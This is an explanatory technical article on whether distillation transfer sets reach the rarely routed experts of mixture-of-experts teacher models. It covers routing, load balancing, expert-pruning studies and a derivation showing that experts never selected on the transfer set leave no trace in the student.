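# Whether distillation transfer sets cover the behaviour of rarely routed experts in mixture-of-experts teachers

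## How a mixture-of-experts teacher is distilled into a smaller student

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, usually larger network, the teacher. Many large language models, and so many possible teachers, now have a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design. Some of their layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Some experts process far more tokens than others.

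Suppose a teacher uses one of its experts on one token in a million. A developer runs the teacher on ten million tokens of similar text, records the outputs and trains a small student to match them. The expert contributed directly to about ten of those outputs. If the expert were used mainly for Icelandic verse and the developer had chosen ten million tokens of mathematics instead, it would probably have contributed to none. The student normally receives none of the teacher's weights, so it has to learn what the expert adds either from outputs the expert contributed to or by generalising from outputs in which it played no role. How often either happens is still mostly unmeasured.

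### The mixture-of-experts layer

A standard transformer language model is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer as one that replaces the feed-forward network with a set of experts, each with the same structure as that network.

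The input to the layer is a vector x that represents one token. A small network called the router computes a score for every expert from x, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, the gate probabilities. The router then selects the k experts with the highest gate probabilities. Writing S(x) for that selected set, the layer's output is the weighted sum

$$y = \sum_{e \in S(x)} g_e(x)\, f_e(x)$$

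where f_e(x) is the output of expert e and g_e(x) is its weight. In the version that Dai and colleagues give, the weight is the gate probability itself; other models rescale the k weights so that they sum to one. Either way the remaining experts have a weight of exactly zero. The model never computes their outputs, which is where the saving in computation comes from.

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a convenient example because researchers use it so often. It has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and the router selects 8 experts per layer for each token (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3 Technical Report*). As its name indicates, about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters are active for any one token. The dimensions listed in *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) imply about 4.7 million parameters per expert and about 29 billion across all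 6,144 experts, which is nearly all of the model. A single expert is such a small part of the model that a developer could easily overlook it.

Left to itself, a router may drift towards a few favourites. Those experts get most of the training, the others stay undertrained, and Dai and colleagues call the result routing collapse. Developers counter it with load balancing. The common method adds a penalty to the training loss, proportional to

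$$N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens routed to expert i, and P_i is the average gate probability of expert i. The penalty is large when the same few experts have both a high share of tokens and high scores. Another method, which *Function Over Form* (2026) includes among its baselines, gives each expert a bias term and keeps adjusting it according to how far the expert's load is from the uniform level.

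The effect of load balancing depends on which text it is applied to. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that most training frameworks compute the penalty over a handful of sequences at a time, which pushes the router to spread even a page of code evenly over all experts. When they computed it over a much larger and more varied batch, the experts specialised by subject. Many had selection frequencies above 0.2 on mathematical text, whereas none passed 0.15 on mathematics or code under the narrow balancing. The Qwen Team adopted the broad version for Qwen3. A Qwen3 expert can therefore be selected about as often as the others across the training data as a whole but almost never on one subject, so load balancing does not ensure that the particular text a developer picks for distillation will use every expert.

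Some designs also include shared experts, through which every token passes whatever the router decides. Dai and colleagues introduced them to hold common knowledge, so that the other experts need not each keep a copy of it. To the extent that this works, what remains in the routed experts is more specialised, and a narrow choice of text is more likely to miss it. The Qwen3 models have no shared experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, describes, has one in each MoE layer alongside 384 routed experts, 6 of them active per token. (In its first three MoE layers a fixed hash of the token's identity picks the experts. There, which experts a text reaches depends only on its vocabulary.)

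### Distillation and the transfer set

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. They proposed treating a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, rather than identifying it with the parameter values, as people tend to do. This makes it easier to see how a network of a different shape could hold the same knowledge. A student can learn the mapping by training on the teacher's output probabilities, which carry more information than the right answers alone. For example, the teacher may give a picture of a BMW a very small probability of being a garbage truck, but one still many times larger than its probability of being a carrot. Such ratios reflect how the teacher generalises.

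A student learns by comparing its outputs with the teacher's on a set of inputs, now called the transfer set. Hinton and colleagues noted that these inputs could be the teacher's own training data or a separate set, which need not have labels. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, the large teacher made 67 errors on the test images and a small network trained without it made 146. The same small network made 74 errors when it also learned to match the teacher's outputs. The teacher had trained on images shifted by a pixel or two, and the student gained some of the benefit even though its transfer set had no shifted images. The student could also learn to recognise a digit that the transfer set left out, so a student can sometimes learn behaviour that its transfer set doesn't cover.

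A language model takes the text so far as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Developers train students to reproduce this mapping in several ways, which differ in how much of the teacher's computation they expose.

The easiest signal to obtain is text written by the teacher, which the student trains on like any other text. This requires only permission to query the teacher. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), for instance, uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another large model, GLM-5.2, to generate text, without access to their weights, probabilities or hidden reasoning. The drawback is that the student sees only one sampled token at each position, so a continuation to which the teacher gives a 1 per cent chance appears in about one sample in a hundred.

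A richer signal is the teacher's full output distribution. At every position the developer compares the teacher's probabilities p_T with the student's probabilities p_S and adjusts the student to narrow the gap. The usual measure is the forward KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which averages the log-ratio of the two over the teacher's predictions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_v p_T(v \mid x)\, \log \frac{p_T(v \mid x)}{p_S(v \mid x)}$$

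Here x is the text so far and v runs over the vocabulary.

Both of these signals have a weakness that shows up in use. The student trains on text from the teacher or from a dataset, but once released it has to continue its own text, mistakes included. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text and the teacher score it token by token. Kim, Chu and Yang (2025), in *Every Expert Matters*, set out the form that several recent methods use, which pairs student-written text with the reverse KL divergence. This averages over the student's predictions:

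$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_v p_S(v \mid x)\, \log \frac{p_S(v \mid x)}{p_T(v \mid x)}$$

The choice between forward and reverse KL matters most for things the teacher does only occasionally. Suppose the teacher gives 90 per cent to token A and 10 per cent to token B, while the student gives B only 0.1 per cent. With natural logarithms, the forward KL is about 0.37 and the reverse KL about 0.10. If the student's probability for B falls to one in a million, the forward KL rises to about 1.06, while the reverse KL stays below 0.11 however rare B becomes in the student. Forward KL therefore heavily penalises a student for dropping something the teacher sometimes does, whereas reverse KL is fairly tolerant of omissions and mostly penalises a student for doing things the teacher would not do.

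The direction of the KL divergence, the source of the text, and how much of the vocabulary to sum over are separate choices. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes one software library that offers either forward KL over only the teacher's top-ranked tokens or reverse KL estimated from single sampled tokens. DeepSeek-AI chose the exact sum over the full vocabulary for DeepSeek-V4, arguing that estimates from sampled tokens are noisy and can make training unstable.

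On-policy distillation also changes the transfer set, because the developer supplies only the prompts and the student generates the rest. The teacher's router therefore selects experts for the student's text. An expert that the router selects only for passages the student would never generate is never used, however long training runs.

### Which models have mixture-of-experts teachers

MoE is now the normal design for the most capable open-weight models. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) reproduces a June 2026 ranking by human raters in which the top seven open models are all MoE and the eighth is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. Anyone who wants a strong open teacher will therefore probably use an MoE.

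It is less clear how many released small models learned from an MoE teacher. Kim, Yun and colleagues observe that many providers publish small dense models next to an MoE flagship, but typically train them from scratch or make them by pruning and distilling a large dense teacher. Qwen3 is the best-documented exception. The Qwen Team made five dense models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3-30B-A3B by what it calls strong-to-weak distillation. The students first trained on text from the teachers. They then generated their own responses and learned to match the teacher's probabilities on them by minimising a KL divergence. The teacher in this second phase was either Qwen3-32B, which is dense, or Qwen3-235B-A22B, which is an MoE. The pipeline description does not say which teacher each student had, so we cannot be sure that any particular small model learned from an MoE in that phase.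 The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) credits strong-to-weak distillation with making the lightweight models of a later, image-reading series much cheaper to build.

According to model reports from 2026, MoE developers rely heavily on on-policy distillation, though for a somewhat different purpose. DeepSeek-AI trained separate specialist versions of its base model for mathematics, coding and other domains, then merged them by training a single model to match the specialists on text it generated itself, using reverse KL. The teachers and student are all MoE models, and the student is no smaller than the teachers. According to *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter MoE, also went through on-policy distillation from several teachers.

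Distillation from a large MoE teacher into a small dense student is easier to find in research papers. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), for example, distils a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B into dense students of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and compares on-policy distillation with training on the teacher's text. Its experiments are mainly on mathematical reasoning. If the teacher's load balancing worked as Qiu and colleagues found, its experts specialise by subject, which makes this a narrow transfer set.

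### Rare experts and missing behaviour

The router leaves most experts unused on each token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it selects 8 of the 128 experts in each layer, and it may select many of the other 120 a few tokens later. An expert is *unselected* on a given token if it falls outside the top k for that token. An expert is *rarely routed* if the router seldom selects it over a whole body of text.

An expert's selection frequency, q, is the share of tokens in a specified text for which the router selects that expert. The router selects exactly k of a layer's N experts for each token, so the frequencies in a layer always average k/N, which is 6.25 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. A rarely routed expert has a frequency far below its layer's average. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an expert selected for one token in a million would have a frequency 62,500 times lower than the average.

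How often an expert is used depends on the text, so the text has to be stated. *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026) recorded the routing of Qwen3-30B-A3B while it solved mathematics benchmarks. The router never selected 27 of the 6,144 experts (0.44 per cent), and it selected the busiest expert for about 74 per cent of all tokens, 11.8 times the uniform rate. Those 27 experts may be in constant use on some other kind of text.

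Papers on distillation do not always distinguish between experts that are not selected for a particular token and experts that are never selected across the whole transfer set. Kim, Chu and Yang argue that "non-activated" experts hold knowledge that a student could use, but their measurements concern the first kind. An expert not selected for one token may well have handled the token just before. Their finding that consulting such experts helps is therefore weak evidence about experts that are never selected.

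The word "coverage" is also ambiguous. *Expert coverage* is how often the router selects each of the teacher's experts on the transfer set. *Behaviour coverage* is whether the transfer set contains the situations in which a given behaviour appears. If a behaviour depends on a certain expert, the router selects that expert whenever a text brings out the behaviour. A transfer set on which the router never selects that expert therefore cannot contain the behaviour.

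A transfer set can use an expert often without covering everything the expert does. An expert that helps with Icelandic verse might also handle a common punctuation pattern, so a transfer set of ordinary prose could activate it many times without containing any verse. Experts are also used in combination, and there are about 1.4 trillion ways to select 8 experts out of 128. A transfer set can therefore use every expert many times and still leave out nearly all the combinations.

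Even a transfer set that includes the right situations may fail to show the behaviour, depending on the training signal. If the teacher produces the behaviour in one out of fifty answers to a prompt, and the developer records only one answer, that answer will lack the behaviour 98 per cent of the time. If the student trains on the teacher's full next-token distribution, the training signal still includes the 2 per cent probability of the behaviour, at the token where the two kinds of answer diverge.

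## What rarely routed experts contain

A transfer set's failure to reach some of the teacher's experts matters only if those experts do something the others don't. Many of them probably do, because removing the experts that a model seldom uses on one kind of text often makes the model much worse at another kind. But researchers can remove some experts without any measurable loss, and most studies remove dozens at once, so we know little about what any single rarely routed expert does.

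### How unevenly models use their experts

An expert's equal share of the tokens, k/N, has fallen as developers have added experts. It is 6.25 per cent in Qwen3-30B-A3B and about 2 per cent in the newer Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the newer model has 512 experts per layer and selects 10 of them, plus a shared expert. An expert that receives 1 per cent of the tokens is therefore used very rarely in the older model, but about half as often as average in the newer one.

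Actual use is far from equal. Manzoni (2026), in *MoE-Sieve*, ran three small open models on ten datasets, ranging from Wikipedia articles to programming exercises, and counted the selections in every layer. The averages were:

| Model | Routed experts per layer (selected per token) | Shared experts | Routed experts with under half the equal share | Selections going to the busiest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
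| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 (8) | 0 | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 64 (6) | 2 | 11.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 60 (4) | 4 | 5.2% | 37.4% |

Manzoni suggests that shared experts take over general work, so the other experts are used more evenly. The table is consistent with this, but the models also differ in other ways, such as the size of their experts.

Manzoni also describes these models as globally balanced, because the experts' totals over all layers are fairly even, and credits load balancing for this. But expert 5 in one layer and expert 5 in the next are separate networks that share only a number, so one might be busy while the other is idle. Adding up unrelated counts over L layers shrinks their relative spread by a factor of about √L, which is 4.0, 4.9 and 5.2 for these models. Manzoni's measured factors are 4.0, 4.9 and 4.9, so the global balance probably comes from the summing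 rather than from load balancing. Coverage depends on the unevenness within each layer.

Larger models also use their experts unevenly. *Patterns behind Chaos* (Yu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) recorded routing in four models with 235 billion to a trillion parameters. In one layer of Llama 4 Maverick, which selects a single expert out of 128, the router chose some experts over 16 times as often as the average expert. *HELLoRA* (2026) reports that even in Mixtral-8x7B, which has only eight experts per layer, the busiest two typically receive over half of the selections on maths problems, compared with a quarter if all experts were used equally.

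Expert use looks more skewed when the text is less varied. *MoE-Beyond* (2025) found that every expert in the first MoE layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite was selected between 800 and 1,400 times over 122 prompts, which is fairly even, but that a few experts dominated within a single prompt. He, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured a Gini coefficient of 0.43 for the same model on a set of maths problems in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (0 means equal use, and values near 1 mean that a few experts get nearly all of it). Depth probably explains some of the difference, since Manzoni found that early layers are the least skewed.

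The most used experts also change with the subject. For each dataset, Manzoni listed the 16 most used experts in each OLMoE layer. The lists for two sets of programming tasks shared about 14 or 15 experts. Those for programming exercises and Wikipedia articles shared about 4, as two random lists of 16 out of 64 would on average. Language has a similar effect. When Yu and colleagues gave Llama 4 the same exam questions in English and Chinese, only two of the experts used heavily across subjects in Chinese were also among the most used in English.

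*XPERT* (2026) found exceptions in OLMoE, where several experts are used often for code, scientific papers and chat alike. A transfer set on almost any subject would activate these experts.

### Three explanations for low use

A rarely selected expert may specialise in inputs that are rare in the text used to measure selection. If so, removing it should lower scores on those inputs and leave scores on ordinary text unchanged.

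A rarely routed expert may instead be a near-duplicate of busier experts. Removing it alone should barely affect performance on any input, because the router would send its tokens to a similar expert. Removing all the similar experts together should harm performance.

A rarely routed expert may instead be undertrained, like the neglected experts in routing collapse. He et al. calculate that over T training steps, an expert that the router selects with probability p gets about Tp updates, so one selected a hundredth as often as usual gets about a hundredth of the usual training. If it has learned almost nothing, removing it should not hurt the model's performance, even on the tokens it handles.

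For distillation, rarely routed experts are mainly a concern when they are specialised. If an expert nearly duplicates a busier one, the student can learn its behaviour from the busier expert, and if an expert does little, the student loses little by missing it. These explanations can overlap, since an expert for a language with very little training text could be both specialised and undertrained.

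To tell them apart, a researcher would remove rarely routed experts singly and in groups, then test the model on general text and on inputs that the router sends to those experts. Comparing different experts' outputs on the same token would help identify duplicates.

### Counting selections and adding up weights

Selection frequency treats every selection alike, but the router gives the selected experts different weights. Over T tokens, an expert's selection frequency q and its average weight m are

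$$q_e = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[e \in S(x_t)], \qquad m_e = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[e \in S(x_t)]\, g_e(x_t)$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the router selects expert e for token t and 0 otherwise. Suppose the router selects expert A for 10 per cent of tokens with a weight of 0.03 each time, and expert B for 1 per cent with a weight of 0.4. Expert A has ten times the selection frequency, but B has the higher average weight (0.004 against 0.003). On the few tokens where B takes part, it may decide the output.

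Manzoni compared the two measures by listing the busiest quarter of experts under each. The lists were almost identical for OLMoE and similar for Qwen1.5-MoE, but for DeepSeek-MoE they shared only about 12 or 13 of their 16 experts.

The difference is larger in some parts of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 256 experts per layer, of which the router selects eight for each token. *PreMoE* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recorded its routing on programming text. In layer 3, the router selected expert 243 for 8,382 tokens, fewer than any other expert in the layer, but ranked it first on 59 per cent of them. If the order among the eight selected experts were random, that figure would be 12.5 per cent. In layer 57, the router selected expert 205 for 42,802 tokens and never ranked it first.

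Average weight is still only a rough guide to importance. An expert with a large weight may produce a small output vector, or one that has little effect on later layers. The most reliable test is to remove the expert and see what changes.

### What happens when researchers remove experts

He et al. ranked the experts in two models by selection frequency and removed the least-used quarter from each layer. They then tested the models, without retraining them, on seven sets of maths word problems. Average accuracy fell from 77.9 to 64.5 per cent for gpt-oss-20b and from 79.7 to 69.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. They conclude that rarely activated experts hold indispensable knowledge.

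These results favour the specialist explanation but don't quite establish it. Removing a quarter of the experts disturbs nearly every token, even if the router rarely selects each one. Gpt-oss-20b makes 96 expert selections per token (four in each of 24 layers), so if the removed experts received only 5 per cent of all selections, about five selections would change on an average token. Many small disturbances could lower accuracy even if none of the removed experts contained anything distinctive.

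DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite is also sensitive to the number of active experts. With no experts removed but only five active per token instead of six, its average accuracy fell to 73.8 per cent, a drop that accounts for more than half of the loss. Gpt-oss-20b lost only about two points when it used three experts per token instead of four, so its result is better evidence that the removed experts mattered.

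Pei and colleagues ran a more informative comparison. They removed half of the routed experts in every layer of DeepSeek-R1, also without retraining, and varied how they chose which to keep. One version kept the experts selected most often on text from the test's domain. Their own method, PreMoE, counts only confident selections, where an expert's normalised score among the eight selected is at least the top expert's average score in that layer. It then ranks experts by their router scores on those selections. The table gives percentage accuracy on competition-style maths (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

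| Experts kept | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.6 | 73.2 | 69.1 |
| A random half | 54.0 | 39.9 | 27.4 |
| The most frequently selected half | 88.8 | 33.3 | 5.9 |
| The half chosen by PreMoE | 97.6 | 72.2 | 66.4 |

On programming, keeping the busiest half of the experts gave much lower accuracy than keeping a random half. So some experts that the router seldom selects on programming text must be very important for programming. Pei and colleagues attribute the gap to experts like number 243, which the router seldom selects but ranks first when it does. This is plausible, but the accuracy figures come from removing 128 experts per layer at once, so they don't isolate the effect of any one expert.

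The last row shows that the model can also do without half of its experts on a given subject if the right half is removed. Pei and colleagues tested each reduced model outside its own domain to find out whether the removed experts were useless or served other subjects. The model built for programming scored 40.9 per cent on the science questions, against 73.2 for the full model. The one built for science scored 8.5 per cent on programming, against 69.1. Yet the halves chosen for different domains shared 80 to 86 per cent of their experts. Only about 18 to 26 experts per layer differed, and exchanging those was enough to sharply reduce performance on another subject.

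Pei and colleagues also chose a single half of DeepSeek-R1's experts to serve maths, science, programming and general chat together. This version matched the full model's average on maths, science and programming tests. On MMLU-Pro, a broader exam, it scored 71.4 per cent against the full model's 82.3, and adding more domains to the calibration set raised its score to 77.6. Some of the dropped experts evidently helped with subjects that the first tests left out, so a developer who had run only those tests would have wrongly concluded that half of the experts were redundant.

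This is fairly strong evidence that specialists exist, at least in groups. It is weaker evidence about distillation, because pruning removes an expert from a model whose other parts still rely on it. A student has never relied on that expert and may learn another way to do the same thing.

### Experts for particular languages

The idea that experts specialise by language predates current chat models. NLLB-200, a translation system from 2022, covers 202 languages. Its largest version has 1,536 experts, 128 in each of 12 layers, and selects two per token. Koishekenov, Berard and Nikoulina (2022), in *Memory-efficient NLLB-200*, removed 80 per cent of the experts without retraining and tested the pruned model on 53 languages.

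Choosing a separate set of experts to keep for each source and target language lowered the average translation score only slightly, from 36.8 to 36.6. The score is chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Keeping the same experts for all languages lowered it to 35.3, below the 35.8 of a much smaller dense model, so the remaining experts gave no advantage over that model.

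The experts kept in the decoder, the part of the model that writes the translation, depended mainly on the target language. The overlap between two language pairs (the number of experts kept for both divided by the number kept for either) was between 0.55 and 0.87 when they had the same target, and below 0.4 when they didn't. Related languages such as Portuguese, Asturian and French also tended to use similar experts.

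Keeping a single set of experts lowered the score for translation between high-resource languages from 45.4 to 43.2, but hardly changed the score for translation between very low-resource languages (from 26.95 to 26.84). Perhaps the model had learned too little about the rarest languages for losing experts to make much difference. If so, the rarest inputs do not necessarily have the most valuable specialist experts.

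A more recent analysis of MoE language models, *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), found that low-resource languages rely more on experts that other languages don't use, yet the models perform worse in these languages. An expert used by only one language may therefore still handle it poorly. The same study found that early and late layers support language-specific processing, while middle layers serve many languages. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) likewise found that routing for 12 languages other than English diverges most in the early and late layers of most models examined. Phi-3.5-MoE is an exception, and its first layer uses a small set of experts for every language.

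A transfer set in English might therefore activate most of the middle-layer experts that a model uses for Icelandic but miss many of those near its input and output.

Koishekenov and colleagues also noticed that the pruned model would sometimes translate a sentence correctly and then add repetitions, paraphrases or small made-up details. Removing experts can therefore distort a behaviour as well as delete it, and a test that checks only for the right content might miss the distortion.

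### Evidence for duplicates and undertrained experts

Koishekenov and colleagues removed half of NLLB-200's experts, the same half for every language pair they tested, without lowering translation scores. The removed experts were either redundant or of little use, unless they served languages outside the 30 tested.

Duplicates, however, are not always rarely selected. In a post about training MoE models, Li, Jin and colleagues examined a model with 512 experts per layer partway through training. In early layers, the router's scores for the best and eighth-best experts can be nearly tied, so the chosen experts are almost interchangeable with others just outside the top eight. Each can still receive its fair share of tokens, which makes the layer look healthy by selection counts. In later layers, the usual problem was that a minority of experts took most of the weight. Duplication is therefore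 not the obvious explanation for a rarely routed expert in a late layer.

Evidence on undertraining is mostly indirect. *GatePro* (2025) tracked how many experts in a layer remained unused during training. In shallow layers the number typically fell from 128 to almost none within 4,000 steps, and deeper layers took longer. Completely untrained experts should therefore be uncommon in a finished model trained this way, though some may have received much less training than others.

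The weights themselves may contain a clue. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaQ*, examine the eigenvalues of each expert's weight matrices (more exactly, of each matrix multiplied by its own transpose). Under the theory they use, a well-trained matrix has a heavy tail of large eigenvalues, whose density falls off as

$$p(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$$

with a small exponent α. A large α suggests poor training. They found much more variation in α in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE, which have many small experts, than in Mixtral, which has a few large ones. When they compressed several models and gave more numerical precision to the matrices with a small α, the models kept more of their accuracy than under methods that judge importance from a calibration set.

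This supports the idea that some experts are better trained than others, but a poorly trained expert isn't necessarily rarely routed. Plotting α against selection frequency over a broad body of text would be an easy way to check, since calculating α requires no text.

Manzoni found that training small add-on weights for only the most frequently selected quarter of routed experts gave accuracy within one percentage point of training them for all experts. The rarely routed experts stayed in the model and still contributed whenever the router selected them. The result therefore shows that a developer can leave them unchanged when teaching the model a new task, but not that they are useless.

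### Why one expert seldom holds a whole behaviour

A single expert is unlikely to contain everything the model knows about a subject such as Icelandic verse, because many components help process each token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, these include 384 expert outputs (8 in each of 48 layers) and the attention modules. Some models also have shared experts, which make up half of the experts active on any token in Qwen1.5-MoE.

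Attention also lets a rarely routed expert affect tokens that are never routed to it. If the router selects the expert for one token, later tokens can attend to that token and pick up what the expert added, so an expert with a tiny selection frequency could influence a whole passage. Removing an expert changes the input to all later layers, whose routers may then select different experts. Part of the damage from removal may come from this rerouting rather than from losing what the expert held.

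Routers also tend to select experts in recurring groups. Yu and colleagues found that in Qwen3-235B, once the router has selected a given expert, the likeliest 20 per cent of experts in the next layer account for 65 per cent of the selection probability there. Within a layer, in the DeepSeek and Qwen models they examined, the most common 10 per cent of expert pairs account for 60 to 80 per cent of pair occurrences. A behaviour that depends on a rare expert probably also depends on several others that the router selects with it, and a narrow transfer set is likely to miss them together.

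A few experts do matter greatly on their own. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identifies three among the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and ten among the 15,677 in DeepSeek-R1. The three in Qwen3-30B-A3B are the same before and after post-training. According to He and colleagues, removing such experts sharply degrades the model, but these experts are dominant, not rarely routed. A rarely routed expert could conceivably matter as much to one narrow behaviour, and finding it would require testing experts one at a time on the inputs that activate them.

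## Why an expert that is never selected leaves no trace in the student

If the router never selects an expert on the transfer set, the contents of that expert have no effect on the student. The developer could overwrite the expert with random numbers before distilling and still get an identical student. This follows from how an MoE layer works, so no experiment is needed to establish it, but it holds only under certain conditions. The student may also learn the expert's behaviour in some other way.

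### The derivation

Let e be an expert in one of the teacher's layers, and let w be its weights. Suppose the transfer set is fixed and the router doesn't select e for any token in it, including prompt tokens. Consider two teachers that differ only in w.

The layers before e's layer don't contain e, so both teachers compute the same vectors there. The router in e's layer has the same input and the same weights in both teachers, so it selects the same experts. The layer's output is a weighted sum over the selected experts, and e isn't among them, so the output is the same too. Every later layer therefore receives the same input, and the two teachers give the same probabilities for the next token:

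$$p_T(v \mid x;\, w) = p_T(v \mid x;\, w') \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the transfer set and all } w, w'$$

The student has parameters φ, and over n positions its loss is

$$L(\varphi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x_t),\; p_S(\cdot \mid x_t;\, \varphi)\big)$$

where D is the forward KL, the reverse KL or any other measure of the gap. The weights w could affect this loss only through p_T, which doesn't change. The loss is therefore the same function of φ for both teachers, and so are its gradients. If the student starts from the same parameters and sees the same batches in the same order, it takes the same steps and ends up with the same parameters.

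The argument also applies to several unselected experts at once. The router of Qwen3-30B-A3B never selected 27 of the experts on the mathematics benchmarks described earlier, so a developer distilling on that text alone could overwrite all 27 beforehand without affecting the student.

The router is a small exception, because it stores a vector for each expert and uses it to compute that expert's score. If the layer weights each selected expert by its gate probability, as in DeepSeekMoE, the score of e appears in the denominator of every selected expert's weight, so changing that score would slightly change the teacher's outputs. This effect cancels out if the layer rescales the k weights to sum to one. Even when it doesn't cancel out, the student's targets reflect only how close the router came to selecting e, not what e would have computed.

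The full argument seems not to have been published, so people who work on distillation may well take it for granted. Kim, Chu and Yang come closest with their argument about non-activated experts, which receive a good deal of the gate probability in the teachers they examined.

If the router selects the expert a few times, the student can differ, but only because of the positions those selections affect. Each selection could influence every later token in the same document. In a transfer set of ten million tokens, with documents of 4,000 tokens, ten selections could affect at most 40,000 positions, or 0.4 per cent of the terms in the loss, and the influence on most of them is probably slight.

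### An example with two experts

Consider a teacher that takes a single number x as input and has two experts. The router selects expert A if x is 3 or less and expert B otherwise, and the selected expert has a weight of 1. Expert A doubles its input. The transfer set consists of the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the student is a straight line, y = ax + b, which the developer fits by minimising the squared error:

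$$b^2 + (a + b - 2)^2 + (2a + b - 4)^2 + (3a + b - 6)^2$$

Expert B doesn't appear in this expression. The minimum is at a = 2 and b = 0, so the student doubles every input. The table compares the student with three possible teachers on an input left out of the transfer set.

| What expert B computes | Teacher's output for x = 5 | Student's output for x = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 10 | 10 |
| 10 − x | 5 | 10 |
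| 0 | 0 | 10 |

The student is the same in every row, and it is right only if B happens to continue A's pattern.

Now suppose that B computes 10 − x and the developer adds the input 5 to the transfer set. The best-fitting line becomes roughly y = 1.05x + 1.08. The student's output for 5 improves from 10 to 6.35, but its output for 3 falls from the correct 6 to 4.24, because a straight line can't fit both experts. The original error was a *coverage loss*, meaning that the transfer set contained no examples of B's behaviour. The remaining error is a *capacity loss*, meaning that the student is too small to reproduce both experts, and more data from either one wouldn't remove it.

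### Inherited, dropped or distorted

A student has *inherited* a behaviour if it responds as its teacher does to the inputs that bring out that behaviour in the teacher. It has *dropped* the behaviour if it shows no sign of it on those inputs, and *distorted* it if it does something recognisably similar but wrong. For example, if the teacher writes good Icelandic verse, the student might write equally good verse (inherited), reply in English that it can't (dropped), or produce fluent Icelandic that breaks the rules of the metre (distorted).

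These terms describe what the student does, whatever the cause. A student that matches its teacher on Icelandic verse may have learned it from its own pre-training data. A researcher could check this by training a second student in the same way from a teacher with the relevant experts overwritten, and comparing the two students.

A student can distort a missing behaviour because a neural network produces some output for every input. On inputs the transfer set does not cover, that output depends on the student's starting weights and on what it has learned from the frequently selected experts. In the example above, the student applied A's doubling rule to an input that belonged to B. A language model might similarly apply what it knows about English verse to Icelandic. This probably happens mostly when the missing inputs resemble the covered ones but need a different response, though nobody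 appears to have measured how often students of MoE teachers distort a behaviour rather than drop it.

### When the argument holds

The teacher often generates the transfer set. In that case, the developer has to check that the router never selects the expert during generation. If it never does, two teachers that differ only in that expert give the same probabilities for the first token. With the same random seed, they sample the same first token and, by the same reasoning, the same token at every later step.

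Running the teacher over the finished text will normally show which experts were selected when the text was generated, unless the developer has removed something. That might be a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), the teacher's reasoning, or whole answers that failed a quality check. An expert that contributed to a rejected answer may have caused the rejection, and so have influenced the student by keeping that answer out of the transfer set.

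In on-policy distillation, the transfer set changes during training. The argument still applies step by step, since identical scores lead to identical updates and then to identical new text. It holds until the router selects the expert for something the student has written.

Some methods also train the student to match the teacher's hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. Kim, Yun and colleagues tried adding such a loss term for every layer. This exposes more of the teacher's computation, but an expert that is never selected on the transfer set doesn't affect the hidden states there either, so it still leaves no trace in the student.

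Other procedures can invalidate the argument. If the developer makes the router select more experts than usual, the argument holds only if the expert also stays outside the wider selection. If the student starts from copies of the teacher's experts, it may contain the expert before distillation begins.

Some developers add random noise to the router's scores during training to give lower-ranked experts a chance of selection. If this noise is left on during distillation, the router could also select experts it would otherwise pass over. An expert with a one-in-a-million chance of selection on each token would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of going unselected over ten million tokens. When two experts' scores are nearly tied, even a rounding difference between runs could change which one the router selects.

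The expert can also have a less obvious influence through the choice between students. Suppose a developer trains several students, compares each with the teacher on a separate test, and keeps the one that agrees with it most. If the router selects the expert on that test, the expert influences which student the developer keeps, even though it had no effect on their training.

### Dense teachers and the missing digit

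In a dense teacher, nearly every weight helps process every token, so the teacher's outputs on one subject also depend on weights that matter mainly for another. A dense teacher can also have parts that leave no trace in the student. A rectified linear unit, common in older networks, outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so a unit that stayed at zero over the whole transfer set would leave none. But an MoE model switches off whole sub-networks, each with millions of weights, by design.

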